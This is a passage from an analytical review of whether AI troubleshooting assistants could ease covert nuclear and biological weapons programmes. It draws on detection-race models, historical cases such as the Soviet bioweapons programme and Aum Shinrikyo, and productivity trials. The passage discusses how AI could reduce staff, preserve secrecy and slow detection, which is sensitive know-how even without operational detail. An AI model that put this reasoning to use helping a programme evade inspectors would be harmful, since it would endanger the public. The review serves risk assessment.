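### If AI takes over more than diagnosis

Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that *p* is not fixed, because AI agents can also run software tests, write documentation and coordinate work. If these tasks and diagnosis together make up 60% of the 100-week project, doubling their speed saves 30 weeks, and making them ten times faster saves 54. Wang accepts this and presents the formula as a warning against extrapolating from one fast step, not as a limit on how much AI can help a project.

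Economic history offers some support for this reply. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential, so output depends on the scarcest tasks however plentiful the others become. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as they did. The paper is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated each year.

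The gains may also come suddenly. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a person has to check an AI's work whenever it hands over to a human, but consecutive AI steps can share one check at the end. Once AI is reliable enough to carry out several steps in a row, most of the intermediate checks disappear. The benefit is smaller if steps that need a human are scattered among the others, so software gains more than machinery. An agent fixing a program can read the logs, change the code, run the tests and write up the result before anyone looks at it, whereas an agent helping with the pump has to stop each time someone needs to open the casing or tighten a wire.

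Some writers expect human checking to remain the limit even in purely mental work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking would still hold back growth if AI did 99% of everything else. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), the human effort of instructing, checking and correcting AI grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the AI is. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error between checks to 20% or less, a person has to check the work at least every 22 steps.

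Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and that automated tests could weaken it. The growth also matters less for a project of fixed length. If the agent gets 99.9% of steps right, the same rule requires a check only every 223 steps, so a project of 100 steps would need no check before the end.

Physical steps are harder to remove. Someone still has to make parts, deliver and install them, open machines, run experiments and measure the results. Liang adds clinical trials and regulatory approval, which take time however quickly people think. Wang cites 2021 industry figures that a chip wafer takes about 12 weeks to manufacture on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced designs. In one of Wang's scenarios, AI makes design four times faster and verification twice as fast but barely speeds up manufacturing. This shortens a project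 that ends with a tested chip by 32%, and one that ends with a reusable design and involves no manufacturing by 45%. These percentages come from invented inputs, but even 32% is much more than the 7.5% saved by doubling the speed of diagnostic reasoning alone.

AI might also save physical time by preventing repeats. Wang cites a 2024 survey, sponsored by a software vendor, in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured version. If another round of manufacturing takes 16 weeks, lowering the chance of needing one by 50 percentage points saves 8 weeks on average. That is slightly more than the 100-week project saves when diagnostic reasoning becomes twice as fast. But Wang has no evidence that current agents prevent such repeats.

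## The case that the same help makes dangerous programmes easier

An AI assistant that lets a plant manage with fewer experts could do the same for people building a weapon. Proponents of this view argue that dangerous programmes depend on a few experienced people, who are hard to recruit and might reveal the work to others. If AI can answer some questions that previously only these people could answer, more groups could attempt a programme and the authorities might catch fewer of them. Most of the detailed writing on this concerns nuclear weapons and AI in general, so applying it to troubleshooting requires some inference.

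### What published sources leave out

Papers and manuals mostly describe what worked and rarely explain why attempts failed, so a team that follows one and gets no result may not know what to change. It then needs someone who has seen the same failure before, much as Orr's photocopier technicians needed colleagues with stories about earlier machines.

Suppose a project has ten steps and an inexperienced team has a 50% chance of getting each one right. All ten will work together about once in a thousand attempts. If the team can tell which steps have failed and try each of those once more, its chance of success rises to 75% on each step and 5.6% on the whole project, even though it is no better at doing any of the steps. As in the earlier ten-step example, this works only if a failed step does not ruin the others.

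The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, comes close to this argument in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report based on interviews with 32 experts. According to the report, AI could make tacit knowledge more accessible, or speed up research by identifying dead ends. A team that learns early that an approach cannot work saves the effort of pursuing it.

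A language model cannot learn from failures that nobody published, but many of the faults in a dangerous programme are probably ordinary ones. A faulty sensor or a software crash has much the same causes whatever the equipment is for, and engineers have written a great deal about both. Göpfert and colleagues make the related point that engineering knowledge, though not itself weapons knowledge, makes weapons knowledge easier to apply, partly by helping people develop the supporting equipment. Questions about ordinary faults also look harmless, which makes it harder for an AI provider to know when to refuse.

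### Cheaper engineering for more people

Göpfert and colleagues expect companies to adopt automated design systems only if these solve more technical problems or reduce the cost of development. Either way, they argue, the risk of harmful technology rises unless regulation changes, because people can build more things or more people can build them. High costs have also acted as a restraint, because expensive development has mostly taken place in companies that care about their image. Cheaper development would allow unethical products that such companies would not have paid for.

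They also argue that AI could make it easier for a country to switch from civilian to military work. Engineers specialise over many years, so a country that wants to use a civilian industry to make weapons has to retrain its engineers or find new ones. If AI supplies some of the specialist knowledge, the switch takes less time, and other countries have less time to notice and respond.

Finally, Göpfert and colleagues argue that replacing human engineers with autonomous systems removes people whose conscience might lead them to object to their employer's work or expose it. An assistant would have a weaker effect, because a person still has to do the work and will usually have some idea of its purpose. It could still reduce the number of people who hear about a project, since a technician who asks an assistant for help does not have to describe the problem to a colleague.

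### Fewer people who could give a programme away

Anyone a secret programme tries to recruit may report it, whether they refuse the job or take it. A supplier or customs officer may also wonder why a small company keeps ordering unusual parts. If an assistant lets the programme recruit fewer specialists and waste fewer parts, it reduces both risks. Allison and Herzog (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff needed to "design and conceal the bomb".

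Large staff cuts could make a programme much more likely to stay secret. Suppose a programme employs 200 people for five years, or 1,000 person-years, and each person has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it. The probability that it stays secret is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. With 100 people the probability is 61%, and if they also finish a year early, it is 67%. But if the assistant saves only 7.5% of the work, as in the earlier example of the 100-week project, the probability rises from 37% to just 40%. So if assistants save little work across whole projects, they also do little to keep programmes secret.

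The calculation treats everyone as equally likely to reveal the programme, though a chief scientist knows far more than a guard. It also leaves out the evidence that using the assistant creates. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the provider may be able to see the questions. A programme could avoid this by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers.

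A smaller staff also does little to hide buildings and materials. According to Allison and Herzog, monitoring has long focused on the production of nuclear material because production usually needs large facilities or leaves traces, while later work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories.

### A model of hiding and finding

In the journal *Risk Analysis*, Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software, and technologies that help others find out, such as satellite images and the analysis of trade records.

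They expect AI's ability to help dangerous programmes to improve steadily, because companies have commercial reasons to make general-purpose AI better at mathematics, programming and science, which are also useful in weapons work. Detection, however, has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

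The model gives each side a score. The difference between the two is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI = enabling score − detecting score

In 2025 the enabling score is 20 and the detecting score is 50, so the index starts at −30. The enabling score then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

enabling score after *t* years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *g* sets the speed of growth. The detecting score rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the index:

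chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Under this formula, the chance of detection falls sharply as the enabling side overtakes the other. It is 98% when the enabling side is 10 points behind, 55% when the two sides are level, and 12% when the enabling side is 10 points ahead. The results therefore depend mostly on when the enabling side takes the lead.

Allison and Herzog consider three scenarios for the speed of progress. In "Limited AI", enabling technologies double in capability about every three years and AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. They double every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every 7 months in "Transformative AI". The enabling side takes the lead after about 6.3 years in the first scenario, 4.4 in the second and 1.1 in the third.

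The model assumes that states start secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, and that about 90% of these escape detection once the enabling side is well ahead. Each year in the lead therefore adds about 0.045 expected undetected attempts. The Limited AI scenario has 3.7 such years left in the decade, which gives 0.17 undetected attempts. The same calculation gives 0.25 and 0.40 for the faster scenarios. These figures almost exactly match the full simulation. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−*R*), where *R* is the expected number.

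The paper then adds two variations. In the first, governments invest heavily in detection, which raises the detecting score by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes it more sensitive to the gap. In the second, states notice that detection has fallen behind and begin up to four times as many attempts. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Heavy investment, more attempts |
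|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost removes the risk if AI develops slowly, but hardly changes it in the fastest scenario unless the number of attempts also rises. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing very fast progress would gain more from restricting the technology, or from giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons, than from better detection. They also find that when enabling technologies are growing fast, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

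The "under 1%" figure is partly a result of the choice of a ten-year period. Under the paper's formula, the enabling side overtakes the improved detectors after about 10.3 years, so the risk returns soon after the simulation ends unless detection improves again.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured the starting scores, the ceiling or the size of the detection upgrades. The three growth rates come from other fields, such as the spread of 3D printing, the doubling of transistor numbers and the reported pace of some AI capabilities. None of them measures how quickly AI is getting better at helping a secret nuclear programme. The detection curve is based on the IAEA's target of detecting significant diversions of material about 90% of the time, not on its actual detection rate.

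The rate of attempts has slightly more support. Allison and Herzog multiply ten technically capable states by a 0.5% chance each per year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. As a check, they count four secret programmes exposed since 1991, two of which began before then. Counting only the other two gives about 0.06 a year. But the count can't include programmes that nobody found, which are the ones that matter most here. The assumed rise in attempts matters even more, since it lifts the highest risk with ordinary detection from 33% to 76%. Allison and Herzog say this assumption is based on plausibility rather than precedent.

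The paper also overstates the benefit of raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15%. It reports that this would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In its formula, the change lowers the maximum share of attempts that escape detection at each moment from 90% to 85%, so the risk falls by only about 6%.

Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. It combines AI with all the other enabling technologies in a single score, and it counts an undetected attempt whether or not the weapon works. It therefore can't show how much an assistant would help a team stuck on a fault, but it does show how a modest gain could matter if the two sides were already nearly level.

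### How nuclear specialists' views have developed

An early version of the argument appeared in *AI and atoms*, a 2023 article by He and Degtyarev in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They pointed out that civilian industries already used AI to detect and diagnose faults in equipment such as pumps, to improve production and to search for new solutions. They argued that these methods could be applied to producing nuclear material, and raised the possibility of covert weapons development.

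Their fault-finding example is mostly about algorithms that learn a machine's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when its readings change. These algorithms need data from that machine, which a new secret programme would not have at first. He and Degtyarev thought governments could not control the algorithms, because many were open to everyone, so they proposed controls on sensitive data and computing infrastructure instead. Language models weaken the case for relying on data controls, because they can suggest possible causes of a fault without any records from the machine, though their suggestions will be less reliable.

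By late 2024, some specialists thought concern about language models had gone too far. Bajema (2024) wrote in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, a James Martin Center guide for diplomats, that early assessments of the danger "appear to be overblown". She reasoned that developers had trained most models to refuse harmful requests, that users could not trust the answers without consulting an expert, and that reading could not replace tacit knowledge. She expected all three barriers to weaken as the models improved.

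The second barrier may matter less in troubleshooting than in design. A team that can test a suggested cause and see whether the fault disappears does not have to trust the suggestion. But as with the vacuum chamber earlier, a wrong guess can set the team back more than the advice helps, especially if testing it destroys scarce material.

The later reports express more concern about the future but do not describe a sudden change. Several of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed were seriously worried that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make nuclear material easier to obtain, especially in secret. They also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. The report does not represent a consensus among the 32 experts and does not focus on help for people with little capability.

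In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2026) assessed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years and concluded that AI had not yet revolutionised the field, though the threat needed careful attention. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) is more reassuring about nuclear materials and facilities, which it regards as substantially protected by physical barriers and established security measures. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in that conclusion, but it does not offer the same reassurance about biology or computer security.

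### States, organised groups and lone novices

An AI assistant could save states time and help them keep a programme secret. States already have engineers, money and territory, and many have civilian nuclear industries. In a state with experienced weapons laboratories, an assistant would often repeat what the state's own experts know. It could make more difference in a state with good general engineers but few specialists, as Ide and Talamàs's argument about rich and poor countries would suggest.

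AI help might also change a state's strategy. Allison and Herzog describe states that develop civilian skills and postpone the decision to build a weapon, states that build one in secret, and states that rush to finish one openly. If AI shortens the switch from civilian to military work, a state can postpone the decision longer and still have a weapon quickly. If AI also reduces the number of people involved, secrecy becomes more attractive.

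Allison and Herzog also discuss the objection, which they attribute to the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that commercial AI is now so common that most states already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine had hobby drone racers who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison supports the claim that civilian users can help a state adopt a technology, but it is less useful for judging a nuclear programme, which needs materials and facilities that hobbyists do not have.

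Organised groups with plenty of money may be able to buy equipment and pay a few skilled people, but they can't advertise for specialists or discuss a failed test with outside colleagues. An assistant could provide some of the missing expertise, and these groups can act on its advice because they can run tests and make repairs. Of the three, they may gain the most from troubleshooting help, provided they can get the materials they need.

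In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) judge that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but they do not rule out a crude one. They describe access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck, and troubleshooting advice does not supply that material.

Specialists at workshops funded by the Frontier Model Forum expected AI to help attackers mainly by sorting through large amounts of public information when planning theft or sabotage. Some doubted how much of this was new, since older software can also search large datasets. Troubleshooting help could make more of a difference in a serious cyberattack, because attackers need no controlled material and can test and fix most of their work on a computer.

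Lone novices could learn the most from an assistant but are the least able to use what they learn, because they often have no suitable equipment, no one to ask and no experience of what a normal result looks like. They also tend to ask vague questions, which got the worst answers in the shipyard tests. Trials with novices can measure how much of the advice they turn into results.

Even a large improvement may leave a novice with little chance of success. If an assistant raises the chance of getting each of ten steps right from 30% to 50%, success at all ten becomes about 165 times more likely but still happens only about once in a thousand attempts. The danger also depends on how many people try. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 1% when ten people try and 63% when a thousand do.

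Bajema and Zarka distinguish the ability to develop such weapons from the intention to do so, and an assistant could increase ability without affecting intention. By contrast, attempts rise in Allison and Herzog's model because they assume that some states that now hold back would try if they thought they could avoid detection. Their model covers only states, so it does not show whether easier projects would also attract more individuals.

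## The case that hands-on skill, materials and organisation still stand in the way

Several researchers who have studied past weapons programmes think a lack of advice was rarely the main obstacle. The programmes also needed materials, equipment, practical skill, and an organisation in which people could work together for years. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. If these researchers are right, most of the work would remain even if an AI assistant answered every question correctly.

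The barriers fall roughly into three groups. The first is the need for knowledge, both written facts and tacit knowledge. The second is the need for materials, which include equipment and sites as well as the substances themselves. The third is the need for organisation, which means finding staff, keeping them and coordinating their work, usually in secret.

### Skills that die with their owners

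MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons even though the physics is in textbooks, because designers learn much of their craft from other designers. If they stopped work and died without training successors, anyone who later wanted such weapons would have to repeat much of the original invention.

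Part of the evidence is how badly physicists misjudged the work of building the first atomic bomb. According to the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

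Copying the atomic bomb was also slow. A spy passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but Soviet scientists took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some British scientists had worked on the American project.

These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war. That would have taken years even with perfect instructions. A better test would be a team that had the materials and the documents but no experience. Dennis describes a case close to this in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal. The United States decided in 1952 to set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California.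 Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience may be only part of the reason.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at both laboratories, who insisted that their computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

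Dennis concludes that inexperience slows a programme down rather than stopping it, with more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait for results. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is therefore strongest for the sophisticated weapons of established nuclear states and weaker for a group that would settle for a crude one.

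### Teams, managers and secrecy

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about biological weapons but gives more weight to organisation. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programmes. In an article and a 2014 book, both titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that a programme's success depends on how its leaders organise and manage the work, and on the social environment in which staff work. These affect whether staff share what they learn and use it to solve problems.

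Keeping a team together matters because some knowledge belongs to the team and not to any one member. After the Soviet Union collapsed, foreign governments paid its weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes to keep them from taking their skills to Iran or North Korea. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that this was fine where the important knowledge was personal, but that where it was shared, the payments preserved teams that could have restarted a programme.

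Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Managers of a secret programme divide up the work so that nobody knows too much, and a scientist who is stuck may never learn that someone in another section has solved the same problem. Managers also choose people they trust over people who know the subject. In Iraq's programmes, loyalists replaced competent scientists, and a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's biological programme. Someone in a job beyond his ability may impose more secrecy to hide his failures.

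Buying equipment does not solve these problems. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Iraq and Libya both acquired uranium enrichment machines that stayed in their delivery crates because nobody knew how to use them and some parts were missing.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union put more money, expertise and facilities into biological weapons than the United States did, and still fell short of its aims. In the 1970s it created an institute called Vector, which recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk. They needed about five years to learn the weapons work, even with training from experienced scientists at another institute. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from when they started, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

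Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review her book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* and summarise why she thinks the Soviet programme did so poorly. Central planning was rigid, supplies were short, and politicians interfered. The programme also continued after the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and hiding it raised the cost and harmed the science. Staff came to focus on following procedures correctly, and some results were fake. An AI assistant could have done little about this, because a team can't troubleshoot an experiment if nobody will admit that it failed.

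Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, asks how such a badly run programme achieved anything. It reportedly produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. In 1979 some anthrax leaked from a facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts among its faults, may have helped by shielding its scientists from the authorities in Moscow.

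Hymans also complains that the book never defines success. The Soviet programme struggled for years to produce weapons that an army could rely on, but it could already have caused a catastrophe. Its failures are therefore less reassuring about groups that do not care about military reliability.

The American programme fits the theory poorly for a different reason. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits it with letting people share knowledge and be creative. Yet after almost three decades, the programme still had no biological weapon that met the military's needs. She attributes this to poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority, so good teamwork among scientists was evidently not enough.

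### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make both chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult's biological weapons programme failed, although Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive non-state programme yet discovered. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the biological programme has received far less attention than the chemical attacks.

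Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme partly to staff who lacked the relevant expertise and partly to secrecy. For example, the cult moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons and lost tacit knowledge in the process.

But the same cult, with the same leader and the same need for secrecy, also carried out the chemical attacks. Poor organisation therefore can't fully explain why the chemical effort killed people and the biological one did not. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on the accounts of key insiders to study the difficulties in both. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, offered one explanation when he presented the first edition. He said the biological work needed a hands-on feel, whereas people with the right training could do the chemical work by following instructions (CNAS,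 *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

If Danzig is right, the case supports the claim that a lack of tacit skill can stop a programme, but only for some kinds of work. It also shows that a badly run organisation can still cause mass casualties.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American officials worried about how many more countries would get nuclear weapons and, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), wanted to know which country would be the last, or "nth". From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California tested how much a few capable physicists could do with public information alone. The three it hired had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

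Only two people worked on the design at a time. David Dobson started with David Pipkorn, who left early and was replaced by Robert Selden. According to a State Department notice in the National Security Archive's collection, they worked part-time and reached a workable design in about three years. The laboratory had planned on one year. If part-time meant half-time, the design took about three person-years.

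This counts against the strongest version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since two inexperienced people got a long way without veteran designers to teach them. But they had an advantage over the original designers because, as the National Security Archive points out, everyone had known since August 1945 that such a bomb was possible.

However, the experiment ended with a design on paper. The blog post *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) stresses that designing a bomb is very different from producing the nuclear material, making the parts and assembling them without being killed. The physicists never had to deal with a part that did not fit or a machine that broke down, so the experiment reveals little about how a small team copes when physical work goes wrong. It also left out most organisational barriers, because a government laboratory paid the physicists and they did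 not have to hide from the authorities.

Faster design might not bring a weapon closer, because design may not be the step that determines how long the project takes. If a state needs eight years to obtain the material and works on the design in the meantime, finishing the design sooner doesn't shorten the eight years.

### Knowledge that people can write down or show

One reply to these arguments is that tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. According to Dennis, PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for one gifted technician in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built the method into machines, and laboratory workers now need only training on the machine. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful about how much skill such machines replace. She cites a former student's finding that a PCR machine automates only the temperature changes, and that people must still solve the problems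 it creates.

Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put the first kind into words, but they usually discover it only when they work side by side. The second is too complex or unconscious to explain, and passing it on takes long collaboration.

One of her own examples involves both. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists thought they were lying. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory that his colleagues had greased the thread with oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. An assistant could convey that trick in a sentence, if anyone had written it down. The British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the results,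 and they probably persevered because they had seen that it could be done.

Pictures may convey some of what words cannot. Experienced biologists can often tell by looking whether cells are healthy. An interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley whether she would worry about an automated helper that could do the same. She doubted that a machine could capture this skill and thought the work would always need a human somewhere. She appears to have said this in 2023, and models have since become much better at reading images, so laboratory trials with recent models are better evidence on this point than her prediction.

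Words and pictures don't help much with conditions that nobody measures. In one reported case, a Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a standard technique. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. An AI assistant might usefully have suggested the water early on, but the researcher would still have had to test it, along with any other differences between the laboratories that might matter.

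### A substitute for the missing colleague

An assistant may be more valuable when it replaces someone a programme cannot hire or consult. Many American physicists of the 1930s built radios as a hobby, and Dennis points out that this taught them to solder, read circuit diagrams and diagnose faulty valves. An assistant could help staff who lack this background with the diagrams and the diagnosis, but they would still have to learn to solder.

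This reply is especially strong against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about secrecy, because an assistant reduces the harm that secrecy does to the work. A scientist who is not allowed to talk to the next section can ask the assistant instead, and a manager the leader chose for loyalty can ask it to explain a report he does not understand.

An AI assistant with only general knowledge has no access to what another section of the programme learned last month. It would need to search the whole programme's records. The leaders would then have to gather in one place the information they had kept apart for security, and one defector or intruder could reach all of it. If they refuse, the assistant can help with ordinary faults but not with those whose explanation is in another section's files.

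The loyal manager also has to recognise bad advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools create new problems, and that an inexperienced user often cannot tell whether a failure comes from his own mistake or a fault in the tool. She says that, likewise, someone who knows nothing about an AI tool cannot judge whether its suggestions are feasible. This matters more in biology, where she says a failed attempt can waste weeks, than for simple faults, where the user can quickly test a suggestion.

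### A programme that needs only one success

Past failures are also less comforting if one success is enough to cause a disaster. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter Aum. A group that keeps trying may eventually succeed, and advice that explains each failure would improve its next attempt.

The historical record is too short to rule this out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book examines three smaller secret programmes (Iraq, South Africa and Aum) and counts all three as failures. Even if each had had a 50% chance of success, all three would have failed one time in eight. Hymans also disputes the South African case, because that programme did provide the assassination weapons its leaders had asked for.

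The interviewer raised the worry that these programmes may have failed because they happened to have bad managers, and that the next group might have a good one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that secrecy itself pushes leaders to value loyalty above competence and to keep people apart, so a better manager would face the same pressures. She adds that the groups began without suitable expertise, though this is less of a barrier if an AI assistant can supply part of it.

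Still, each new attempt uses up materials and time and gives the authorities another chance to notice. An assistant that makes weapons look easy to build could also draw in people who have no realistic chance of success. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them.

### What better advice would change

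Better advice could help a team that lacks written knowledge and some kinds of tacit knowledge, mainly the ability to recognise what has gone wrong. It could also partly make up for missing specialists and for sections that may not talk to each other. But it does not supply nuclear material, specialised equipment or practice, and it does not make leaders accept bad news or keep a team together.

Advice can still matter, although the remaining barriers limit what it can achieve. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 20% chance of holding together as an organisation. If these chances are independent, it succeeds 1% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2), and an assistant that supplied all the knowledge would raise this to 2%. For a group with only a 5% chance of acquiring the knowledge, the same assistant would raise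 the chance of success from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase. These figures overstate the assistant's effect, because advice cannot supply all the tacit knowledge.

AI assistance could make more difference where materials are easier to get. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that nuclear programmes face barriers of both material and knowledge, whereas materials and equipment for biological work have many civilian uses and are much harder to restrict. She therefore considers knowledge the main barrier to biological weapons. If she is right, an assistant that could actually pass on practical skill would weaken her case for reassurance most in biological weapons work.

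## How much time assistants save in finding faults

The best evidence on how much faster people find faults with an assistant comes from computer administration and technical support, where most of the clues are already on a screen and researchers can time thousands of cases. There is much less evidence on machinery, and most of it measures how well the software answers questions rather than how long a technician takes to get a machine running again.

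### A randomised trial with IT administrators

IT administrators manage a company's user accounts and devices. When an employee cannot sign in, for example, they search the records for the rule that blocked her. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested whether Microsoft's assistant, Security Copilot, helps with this work. Copilot can search the company's sign-in records, security policies and device data and summarise what it finds, so the administrator does not have to collect the information or explain the situation to the model.

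The two Microsoft researchers recruited 182 freelancers online and gave a random half of them access to Copilot. They later excluded one person who had rushed through the tasks and scored worse than guessing. Everyone worked on the records of a simulated company and could search the web and use other AI tools. A quarter of the people without Copilot said they had used another AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, so the trial compares Copilot with ordinary resources rather than with working unaided.

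The participants had to find out why users could not sign in, explain what certain security policies would do, and identify which settings or policies were causing trouble on a device. They could read the records but not change anything, so the trial measured diagnosis but not repair.

People with Copilot scored 34.53% higher and took 29.79% less time. The time figure is partly an estimate. Someone who gives up on a hard question finishes early, so comparing the recorded times would have favoured the less accurate group. Bono and Xu therefore estimated how long the people without Copilot would have needed to match the accuracy of those with it. The table shows the results by type of question. They estimated the times in each row separately, so the rows do not add up to the total.

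| Type of question | Score without Copilot | Score with Copilot | Minutes without | Minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an answer | 0.67 of 3 | 1.66 of 3 | 43.8 | 17.0 |
| Select all that apply | 2.71 of 4 | 3.30 of 4 | 20.1 | 15.3 |
| Choose one answer | 1.80 of 4 | 2.01 of 4 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| All questions | 5.18 of 11 | 6.97 of 11 | 63.1 | 44.3 |

Copilot helped most when people had to write their own answers. It slowed them down on the simplest questions, partly because it takes time to respond and partly because they were still learning to use it. If the first of these questions is excluded, the difference in time could be due to chance.

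The written tasks, like real faults, came without a list of possible answers, but they may still be a poor guide to real work. Two of the three required a summary, which language models are good at. Another language model graded the answers by counting the key facts in them, so an administrator who correctly named the one cause that mattered could have scored badly.

Copilot reduced the time spent on sign-in problems by 45%, but the time spent on device faults by only 16%, or about two minutes out of twelve. Device faults are closer to a maintenance technician's work. However, all the device questions were select-all questions, so the format rather than the faults may explain the smaller saving.

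### Security teams at work

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examined whether an assistant still helps security teams after months of use on real problems, which a session of about two hours cannot show. These teams investigate possible attacks on a company's computers. The study measured how the time to resolve an incident changed in 89 organisations that had started using Copilot, and compared this with the change in 88 similar organisations that had not. Comparing the changes removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a wave of unusually difficult attacks.

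By the third month, the organisations with Copilot were resolving incidents in 30.13% less time than the comparison suggested they would have without it. The estimates for the first two months were 3% slower and 13% faster, and either could be due to chance. Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to fit the tool into their work. The third-month figure is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range from less than 1% to about 51%.

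The measured time runs from when an analyst opened an incident until she marked it resolved, so it includes repair as well as diagnosis, but not the time the incident spent waiting for an analyst. The figure also excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours, though extending the limit to two days gave a similar result.

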